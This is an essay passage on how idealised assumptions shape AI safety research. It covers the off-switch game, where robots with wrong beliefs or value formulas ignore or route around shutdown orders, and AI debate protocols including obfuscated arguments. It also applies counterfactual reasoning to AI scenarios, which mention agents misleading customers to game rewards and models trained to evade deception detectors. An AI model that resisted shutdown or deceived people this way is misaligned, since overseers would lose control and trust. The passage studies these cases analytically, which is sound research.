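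The calculations so far use the robot's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot believes the probability is 0.95, it values waiting at 8.5 and acting at 9. It therefore acts, and the human gets 2 on average, which is 3 less than if it had waited, even though the robot reasoned correctly from its beliefs.

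*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse mistake. CIRL is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, and it describes a robot that tries to learn what a human wants. Carey's robot correctly assumes that people rarely err, but it may have the wrong formula for what they value. Only the human knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she advises.

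The typing error and the harmful value of θ coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the payoff were the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help. According to the robot's formula, no sensible person would want to stop it, so it treats her order to stop as one of her rare mistakes.

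Carey then supposes that the robot has to obey a shutdown order. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This strategy earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the typing error and 0 in the rest. It works until the robot finds a route on which nobody can give the order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when its formula is correct. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned works if the detour lowers its reward, but fails if the detour raises it even slightly.

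The essential assumption here was that the robot gives the truth some probability. Carey objects that people want an off switch for the occasions when the rest of the design has failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on the rest being correct. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. His figures show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines milder errors and finds that a robot obeys too little if it overlooks something people care about, and obeys more if it considers irrelevant factors. It recommends that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

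### When the human knows less than the robot

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but gives each player private information. In its main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Another program has written code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

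| Human's system | Value of running legacy code (for 1.0) | Value of running modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0 she might gain 3 or lose 5, so she stops the robot. On version 2.0 she might lose 1 or gain 5, so she lets it run. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human and robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This raises the average to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other plan is as good.

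So the robot bypasses its off switch half the time, even though the human is rational and the robot wants exactly what she wants. The essential assumption was about her knowledge. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always wait for her decision without loss if its information adds nothing to hers, and never needs to wait if her information adds nothing to its own.

If the robot could tell her "legacy" or "modern" before she decided, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. This works whenever the robot can report everything it has seen, but giving it only a slightly larger vocabulary, or letting the human see more, can make it wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan rises in value from 1 to 4/3, but it requires the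 robot to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

This robot's disobedience maximises what the human wants as the model measures it, but Garber and colleagues say that this measure may leave out some of what people want, so a designer may still prefer a robot that waits. They add that nobody yet knows whether cases like theirs are common in practice. Their model keeps the assumptions of shared goals, free advice and a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original game to many decisions. In that version, the machine's reason to defer comes from rewards it has learned, and it has no built-in doubt about what people want.

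### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Most of this work on the off switch keeps the basic game and changes what the players know or how well they reason. In research on AI debate, by contrast, each time an assumption proved essential, researchers designed a new procedure that didn't need it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an express service takes two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of comparing everything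 about the two places.

The debate theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check answers to some hard questions without help. By judging a debate between optimal players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

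For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about forty rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, so the judge has to check that number and some addition instead of a trillion numbers.

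The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their own modest experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to convince a simple classifier, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

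The conclusion about debate turned out to depend on optimal play. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims so hard to check that neither side can find the false one. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that she is wrong. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. With unlimited computing power Bob could find the factor, but without it he would have to solve a problem so hard that common encryption systems rely on its difficulty. He has to guess which range contains the factor, and Alice will probably win.

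### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice now has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the argument takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps of computing, and the number of questions for the human doesn't depend on *T*.

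That version assumes a human always gives the same answer to the same question. A second theorem lets answers vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because she predicts that 75% of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. This theorem needs the new assumption that small shifts in human answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If no answer's probability shifts by more than δ, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*.

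The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for an argument of a million steps the method saves work only if *K* is well below 1,000. If *K* stays fixed, the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Even when *K* is 1, the procedure as printed requires roughly 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system would presumably need far fewer judgements.

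Both theorems also cover a narrower range of questions than the original debate did. The 2023 debates work only when somebody could write out the full argument and a patient human could check all of it. The original debate didn't require this, so it could address a claim about every number below a trillion, even though nobody could write out a check of each one. The 2023 debates also assume the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

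*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to bring back the shorter debates. Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They then break that part up in the same way, and continue until they reach something a human can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right.

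Suppose Alice makes an argument with ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same thing again, the next error is about 0.01. Alice gains very little, so Bob can beat the argument without finding the flaw.

The main theorem shows that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her average winnings low using not much more computing power than she has. It also shows that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if her system can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each part is wrong with probability at most ε.

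A claim with five parts, all true, illustrates what stability requires. If the claim needs all five, ρ is 5. If it needs only a majority, at least three parts have to fail before the conclusion does, and ρ is 5/3. In a debate of depth 3, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ⁴, which is 0.0016 in the first case and about 0.13 in the second. Bob has to keep a liar's winnings below that figure, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so he needs about 6,600 times as much in the first case. Each extra part also multiplies his computation by roughly eight. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence better than long arguments in which every step must be correct.

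This kind of debate needs stability to accept true arguments, but not to reject false ones. If few real arguments are stable, it will reject many correct answers, which makes it less useful, but it won't accept more false ones. A further theorem shows that Alice will almost always answer correctly if both conditions nearly always hold and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Whether real training reaches such an equilibrium is an empirical question.

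According to a July 2026 revision, the main theorem of an earlier version was wrong because the definition of stability used the probability of each part given the others instead of the probability of each part by itself. Three researchers who joined the project as authors found the error and repaired the proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is about stability and presents another debate procedure.

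Other recent work removes one of the debaters. The 2023 work used two debaters because the classic theorems about a single prover fail when the answer depends on human judgements that can't be written as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient proofs by a single system in this setting. These proofs need their own assumptions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives two that work: either the conclusion survives when a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, or the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

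Researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the debaters much further than those about the judge. The 2023 theorem allows human answers to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. In the caffeine example, if most raters share a mistaken idea of what makes a study flawed, Alice can win by predicting their mistake.

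## What else has to change in the imagined world?

In a mathematical model, a researcher can replace a perfect judge with a fallible one and leave the rest alone, because she specified the rest herself. A premise about the real world is harder to handle because it implies other changes. For example, if nobody had ever worried about advanced AI, some of today's companies would not exist, and we have to decide which ones. We call these further differences the premise's accompanying changes.

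The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the difficulty in "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947), using the example of a dry match with plenty of oxygen around it. Nobody strikes the match, and it doesn't light. Most people would say that if somebody had struck it, it would have lit. That conclusion follows only if we combine the premise with the dryness, the oxygen, and a law that dry matches light when struck in oxygen. All of these are true, so it seems fair to use them.

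But the match didn't in fact light. Suppose we keep that fact and the presence of oxygen, and leave out the fact that the match was dry. A struck match that has oxygen and doesn't light can't be dry. We have now "proved" that if somebody had struck the match, it would have been wet, using only the premise, true facts and the same law as before.

Goodman answered that we may keep only facts that are cotenable with the premise, meaning facts that would still hold if the premise were true. If somebody had struck the match, it would still have been dry, but it would no longer have been unlit. This is plainly right, but it is circular, because "it would still have been dry" is another counterfactual, and to check it we must already know which facts are cotenable with striking the match. Goodman recognised this problem and could not solve it.

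People also choose which facts to keep in the imagined world when they argue about AI safety. Suppose a company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and critics say that another week of testing would have prevented the harm. The critics keep the fact that testers usually find such flaws. The company's lawyer instead keeps the fact that the harm happened, and concludes that testers would have found nothing in the extra week.

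### The most similar world

Robert Stalnaker's "A Theory of Conditionals" (1968) starts from how people reason from a supposition. They add it to their beliefs, adjust their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and see whether the conclusion follows. Stalnaker turned this into the now popular rule that a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the closest possible world where the supposition is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the closest is the one that differs least from reality. David Lewis developed a similar theory in which several worlds can tie for closest.

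To apply the rule, we need some account of what makes worlds similar. A world where the match is struck could also differ from ours in that the match lights, or in that it is damp and stays unlit. We have not yet said which difference is bigger.

Kit Fine raised a more dramatic version of this problem, which Lewis (1979) quotes and tries to answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or at least we can imagine circumstances that make it true. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. If the closest world is the one that looks most like ours, Fine's sentence is false.

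Lewis replied that counterfactuals don't depend on the kind of similarity we judge at a glance. He imagined a world with a fully automatic launch system that nobody can stop. The world's laws are deterministic, so the state of things at one moment fixes the state at every other moment. He then compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of the original world.

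| World | What happens | Miracles | Exact match with the original history |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and events take their course | One small one | Until shortly before he presses |
| Different past | Nixon presses the button without any breach of the laws | None | At no time, however remote |
| Dead signal | As in War, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small ones | Until shortly before he presses |
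| Cover-up | As in Dead signal, but the fingerprint, the memories, the sound on the tape and every other trace vanish too | A small one and an enormous one | At all times except a short gap |

Lewis ranks worlds first by whether they avoid large, widespread miracles, then by how long they match the original world exactly, and then by whether they avoid small miracles. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about as much as nuclear war. Cover-up is therefore more distant than War because it needs an enormous miracle, and Different past is more distant because it never matches the original world. Dead signal matches for exactly as long as War does but needs one more miracle. War is therefore the closest world, which makes Fine's sentence true.

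As a rule of thumb, a scenario writer can leave history as it was until shortly before the premise, bring the premise about by the smallest change that will do it, and then let events run without steering them back towards a familiar outcome. The last step is easy to forget, because a writer who wants a recognisable ending will be tempted to add another change, like the dead signal, to reach it.

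The rule can't settle cases where people disagree about the counterfactual, because Lewis found his ranking by working backwards from counterfactuals that people already accept, as he openly said. There are also technical objections. Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, points out that one could also answer Fine by banning miracles from the closest worlds. That leaves only worlds like Different past, and we know far too little to say what would happen in them. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's theory makes the past, and not just the future, depend on the present. Lewis had relied on the claim that wiping out all traces of an event takes an enormous miracle. Elga uses the physics of irreversible processes, such as cooking an egg, to argue that a small miracle can be enough. This is a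 serious problem for a theory of what counterfactuals mean, but less of one for somebody who only wants to know where to begin a story.

Lewis also allowed that people sometimes reason from the premise back to its causes. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis called this a back-tracking argument. He thought that it could be correct in a special context, but that we normally hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

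### Altering one variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a more practical account, most fully in *Causality* (2000). The reasoner lists the variables and writes an equation for each, showing how its causes determine its value. For the match, "lit" equals "struck and dry and oxygen present". An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. That variable's causes stay as they were, because it no longer depends on them, and only its effects can change.

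To evaluate a counterfactual, Pearl first uses the evidence to fill in the actual values, so the match is dry and nobody has struck it. He then sets "struck" to true and recomputes whatever depends on it. Dryness doesn't depend on striking, so the match stays dry, and it lights. This rules out the wet match without deciding which worlds are most similar. But somebody has to supply the equations for what depends on what, and a person who knows that striking a match doesn't affect its dryness already knows the sort of thing Goodman was asking about. Pearl's method makes that knowledge explicit and keeps the reasoner consistent, but it can't produce the knowledge.

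Suppose, to take a premise from alignment research, that AI companies had a tool that reliably detects when a model is deceiving its users. Imagine an industry of 100 companies, 20 careful and 80 hurried. Eighteen of the careful companies and eight of the hurried ones have built the tool. When it gives a warning, a careful company acts on it 90% of the time and a hurried one 20%.

One researcher might treat the premise as an intervention that gives every company the tool without changing how careful any of them is. Companies would then act on (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.2)/100, or 34%, of warnings. Another researcher might ask how a company would come to have the tool, and notice that it is usually because the company is careful. Among the 26 companies that have it, the rate is (18 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2)/26, or about 68%. If she imagines a whole industry of companies like those, her rate is twice as high,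 although both researchers would say they had assumed that every company has the tool.

Both figures are correct. A foundation considering giving the tool away needs the 34%, and an insurer who learns that a client has it needs the 68%. It would be a mistake to use the 68% for the foundation's decision. Stories about good outcomes in AI make this mistake easy, because their writers like to explain how the outcome came about, and whatever explains it tends to help with everything else too.

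In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread, but if he hadn't been shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. He thinks we should simply remove the oatmeal, because asking what would have happened without it is different from asking what would have happened in the likeliest circumstances in which there was none. The second question also requires asking how those circumstances came about, and so on without end. He adds that we should ignore effects that come only from the strangeness of the change, such as his becoming paranoid because the oatmeal had vanished.

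The regress is a less serious problem than Virmajoki suggests, since a reasoner can stop one or two steps back, where the causes are ordinary, though she should say where she stopped. He is right that we must decide what to do with intermediate effects. We can ask what would have become of Finland without the Winter War of 1939–40, or without that war but still allied with Germany. In the second case we hold fixed one of the war's likely effects, the alliance. Both questions are reasonable, but the more such effects we hold fixed, the harder it is to find a real case to compare with the imagined one.

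### Six tests for imagined history

Historians rarely have equations, but they can use the six tests that Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The first is clarity, which means that a writer should say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and change one cause at a time. The second is Goodman's cotenability, which requires the principles connecting the premise to the conclusion to fit with each other and with the premise. The third is to rewrite as little well-established history as possible, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles. The fourth and fifth are that the connecting principles should agree with established theory and with established statistics. The sixth is that these principles should be projectable, meaning that they have consequences somebody can check elsewhere. "All my shirts are Adidas" fails this last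 test because, although it may be true, we can't use it to work out what brand a new shirt would have been.

A dispute about railways shows how an argument can fail the cotenability test. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. One argument for this is that Americans would have invented cars sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of innovation that implies cars would have arrived fifty years early should also imply that railways would have been invented, which contradicts the premise.

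Virmajoki replies that we should remove only the railways and keep our theories true. To show that such a premise makes sense, he uses the example of a bacteria colony that doubles every hour. Given how it started, the colony could not have had 8,000 members when it had 4,000, but we can still say that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. This works for the bacteria because the change happens once. Fogel needs railways to be absent for decades, in a country where many people want faster transport and know about steam engines. If demand leads to inventions, people will keep inventing railways, and Fogel will have to remove them each time.

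Virmajoki also rejects the minimal-rewrite test as a general rule, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. He is doubtful about the last two tests because social scientists can rarely check a principle in isolation. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is not disturbed by this and would rather map the histories that different theories allow. That seems sensible for exploring possibilities, but it doesn't much help somebody who has to choose between two of them.

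### A world that never took advanced AI seriously

"The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline" (2025), by David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, is a good case for these tests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some critics blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and others who warned about AGI for starting the race to build it. Their warnings helped to inspire DeepMind and OpenAI, which set out to build AGI safely. Manheim wrote his timeline to dispute the critics' assumption that without the warnings AI would have come later and left more time to make it safe.

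| | Manheim's choices |
|---|---|
| What he changes to make the premise true | Yudkowsky never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. |
| What he changes afterwards | DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Large investments in computing for AI come years later. In 2021 cloud companies quietly sell weak language models as "text parrots". Models as large as GPT-4 arrive in 2026, and much stronger ones in 2027. The makers of advanced chips gain access to equipment that in our world one company controls. |
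| What he keeps | The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, the transformer design behind today's language models, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese laboratories, the pandemic, the demand for chips from cryptocurrency, and the commercial rewards of automation. |
| What he concludes | AI starts more slowly but then advances faster, with hardly any attention to safety. By 2028 the world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and it is probably too late to act. |

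The failures in his world are mundane. A telecoms company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already called and found no fault. Robots in a warehouse put off maintenance until just after the end of a reporting period, so an excellent quarter is followed by a bad month. Managers respond with dashboards and audit trails. Nobody asks what happens if the systems become more generally capable until 2027, and then the question appears only in engineers' support tickets and risk committee minutes.

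Manheim says that his story isn't evidence. He offers it as an alternative to the default story, in which not having the warnings just leaves more time. He considers that story equally fictional.

One commenter thinks that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom "or any direct replacement" would look much more like ours than Manheim's version does. By 2025, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, different people and companies would lead the field, and fewer people would work on alignment. The commenter keeps much of the real history that Manheim drops. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, Deep Blue's victory at chess had been a major cultural event, and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already projecting when computers would match people. The commenter grants that Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but thinks so many people were chasing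 similar opportunities that others would have met instead, perhaps a little later.

Manheim replied that people who say this don't take counterfactuals seriously and assume that technology is predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had, would have concentrated on language models. He said solar and nuclear power show that an available technology can languish without excitement or market pressure. He also argued that founders shape their companies for a long time, and that engineers would not have adopted ideas about AI risk that took a decade of debate to develop, because the premise removes that debate.

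| Test | Manheim's world | The commenter's world |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Weak: many people's beliefs change at once, and so does the chip industry | Better: a few people and their direct replacements are missing |
| Cotenability | Doubtful: something must stop people from acting on familiar ideas for years | Mostly good, but if the ideas were so familiar, why did no replacement appear? |
| Minimal rewrite | Poor | Good |
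| Theory | Founders and early enthusiasm decide which technologies advance | When many people pursue an opportunity, losing a few of them causes only a short delay |
| Statistics | Two examples of technologies that stalled | No figures beyond a guess at the delay |
| Projectability | Companies founded out of concern for safety should behave differently from otherwise similar ones | Laboratories with no link to the missing people should have had similar ideas at about the same time |

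Manheim and the commenter are partly arguing from different premises. Manheim supposes that nobody took AGI seriously, while the commenter supposes only that certain people never existed. Kurzweil and Moravec would still be in the commenter's world, but their presence would contradict Manheim's premise. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (Jeong, 2025) treats causal claims in history as claims about how variables depend on one another, including at values they didn't actually take. If "took AGI seriously" is the variable, its other values could be that researchers had never heard of AGI, that they had heard of it and laughed, or that they wanted to build it and saw no danger. The last of these might well have produced an earlier race than ours.

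Manheim's premise has the same problem as the missing railways. Lewis could get the button pressed by having a few neurons misfire, but keeping a whole profession from taking an idea seriously for fifteen years takes repeated interventions, especially once machines can hold conversations.

Manheim's account of the chip industry is a more specific weakness. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In his story, pandemic shortages and pressure from European regulators lead ASML to license the technology widely to protect the supply of chips for cars. He connects this to the premise by saying that nobody had guarded the bottleneck, but the connection is weak, since most chips in cars don't need ASML's most advanced machines. His ending needs plentiful advanced chips in 2027, yet in our world much of the money for such chips came from the AI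 boom he has removed. The licensing deal is therefore an essential assumption, and like Lewis's dead signal, it brings the story back to where he wants it. When another commenter suggested that the timeline might need more than one point of divergence, Manheim answered that every counterfactual involves a great many assumptions. That's true, but each additional accident that doesn't follow from the premise makes the whole story less likely.

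The commenter has a modest advantage on theory and statistics. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The list shows that replacements are common, but not how many inventions only one person could have made. Manheim's solar example is weaker than it looks, because the price of solar panels fell steeply during the decades when he says people had abandoned them. The obvious way to check projectability is to look at what other laboratories did, but that evidence is hard to use because they could all see what OpenAI and DeepMind were doing.

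None of this supports the view that Manheim attacks. If the commenter is right, a world without the people who gave the warnings would have had at most an extra year and much less alignment research. Manheim could have reached much of his conclusion from this less extreme scenario, without the text parrots or the deal with ASML.

### Changing almost nothing else

In "AI strategy nearcasting" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. He wanted to know which actions would reduce the danger from it, but an action that helps on one view of the future may do harm on another, and nobody knows what the world will be like in thirty years. He took the name from "nowcasting", such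 as FiveThirtyEight's estimates of who would win an election held that day.

His scenario, which borrows many of its assumptions from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, follows an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to think that within about a year they can build AI able to automate scientific research. They train it by trial and error, with people approving or disapproving of what it does on many tasks. Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival releasing something similar but less safe. Nobody understands much of what goes on inside the models. AI has many commercial uses but has not yet pushed economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

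Karnofsky gave several reasons for working this way. A familiar world is easier to picture in detail, and once we know what we would do in it, we can ask how the real future might differ. The assumptions are also most likely to hold if transformative AI comes soon, when people would have the least time to think and preparation would be most valuable. And if we repeat the exercise every few years, we may learn something from how the answers change. He didn't consider this a "good" feedback loop, but he saw some appeal in it because feedback of any kind is rare in the field.

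One reader found the name "nearcast" misleading because nowcasters of elections and the weather have a track record and soon learn whether they were right, whereas nobody can score a nearcast. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The name does make the exercise sound like a measurement, but the complaint adds little to what Karnofsky had already conceded about the method. He wrote that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that he expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects later.

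Keeping everything else the same introduces an assumption of its own. Karnofsky held the economy and the state of technology fixed in his scenario, so the world is still familiar a year before transformative AI and must then change extremely fast. He named this as a main way in which reality was likely to differ from the scenario.

Four years later, some of his assumptions have held up well. AI companies still rely on neural networks that learn by trial and error, and they have plenty of customers without explosive growth in the wider economy. AI research also seems to be moving towards automation, as he assumed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI's "Research acceleration"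 (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. But this evidence doesn't amount to knowing that transformative AI is a year away, and many people doubt that it is. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) expects AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century.

The training assumption has held up less well. In a 2023 essay that used the same method, Karnofsky took some comfort in the best models having learned almost entirely by imitating text, with only a tiny amount of trial and error. He guessed correctly that this would change for the worse. Developers now train models heavily by trial and error, often on tasks that a program can mark without human approval, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025.

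The assumption about delay is the most doubtful. No company has shown that it could wait 6 to 24 months while its rivals held back, although companies do delay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026), and dropped a planned October release, according to Reuters in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests" (September 2026). In early September, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models level at the top of its index. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer promise to pause if it lacked a significant lead. Someone who repeated the nearcast today would probably give Magma close competitors and much less time, and some of Magma's best options would disappear.

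The premise is still counterfactual for the median expert in that survey, but it has become close to a forecast for anyone who expects OpenAI to meet its target, and "a world like today's" is now one in which AI systems already do part of the research.

### Writing the changes down

Manheim and Karnofsky both say a good deal about their assumptions, but the reader has to work out which ones follow from the premise and which are separate choices. Four entries are enough to make the distinction clear. The table gives them for the deception-detection tool and for Karnofsky's scenario.

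| Entry | Every company has the tool | Transformative AI arrives in a world like today's |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the premise | A foundation gives the tool away | Progress continues with roughly the methods of 2022 |
| What the premise causes | More companies receive warnings, and some may train their models to evade the tool | The world changes very fast once the AI exists |
| What the writer holds fixed | How careful each company is, and how hurried | The basic method of training, the limited understanding of what goes on inside models, and Magma's room for delay |
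| What remains undecided | Whether customers find out about the warnings | How well the available safety measures would work |

A writer who prefers a bare intervention can write "nothing" in the first entry and simply assume the premise, as long as she then leaves its causes unchanged. The second entry takes the most work, and people often notice what is missing from it only when they try to tell the story in full, as happened with one policy scenario. Anything in the third entry has to be cotenable with the premise, meaning that it would still hold if the premise were true. If the foundation's gift made hurried companies complacent, for example, "how careful each company is" would have to move up to the second entry.

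The undecided entry is worth filling in because the argument may depend on it. Suppose customers did find out about the warnings, and the publicity led hurried companies to act on 60% of them instead of 20%. The rate for the whole industry would then be 66% instead of 34%. The premise that every company has the tool is consistent with both rates, but the claim that the tool would stop most dangerous releases is true only if customers find out.

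## What is learned by assuming unlimited computing power?

Assuming unlimited computing power seems to change very little else, unlike assuming a different history, because a program gives the same answer on a fast computer as on a slow one, only sooner. Researchers can therefore work out what a program would do on a computer too large to exist, which they call unbounded analysis. The early history of computer chess shows why they find it useful.

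### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel toured the United States with a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) that a person was hiding in the box. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess.

Poe accepted that Charles Babbage's machine could calculate, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and gears can carry it out. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the last, and a machine would also have to deal with "the indeterminate will of his antagonist". He thought this amounted to a mathematical proof that a machine could not play chess.

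A chess machine only needs a reply to each move its opponent might make, so it doesn't have to know which one the opponent will choose. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how it could find the best reply. The machine follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. (Games can't go on for ever, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) It marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards to mark the earlier positions. On its own turns it picks the best move, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the machine. Once every position is marked, the machine can play perfectly.

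Nobody could run a chess program that searches every possible game. Shannon estimated that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

He therefore proposed searching only a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position is, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn). The machine works backwards from these estimates just as it would from real wins and losses. In his small example, White has three possible moves, which are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first.

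In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Faster hardware accounts for much of the progress, but programmers also needed new ideas. One of them, alpha-beta pruning, lets a program skip moves that can't affect its choice. In Shannon's example, once White knows that the first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second as soon as it finds a reply worth −7. At best, the program has to examine only about the square root of the original number of positions, so it can look twice as far ahead in the same time. Even with this pruning, a search of the whole game would involve 10⁶⁰ variations.

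### What the chess example supports

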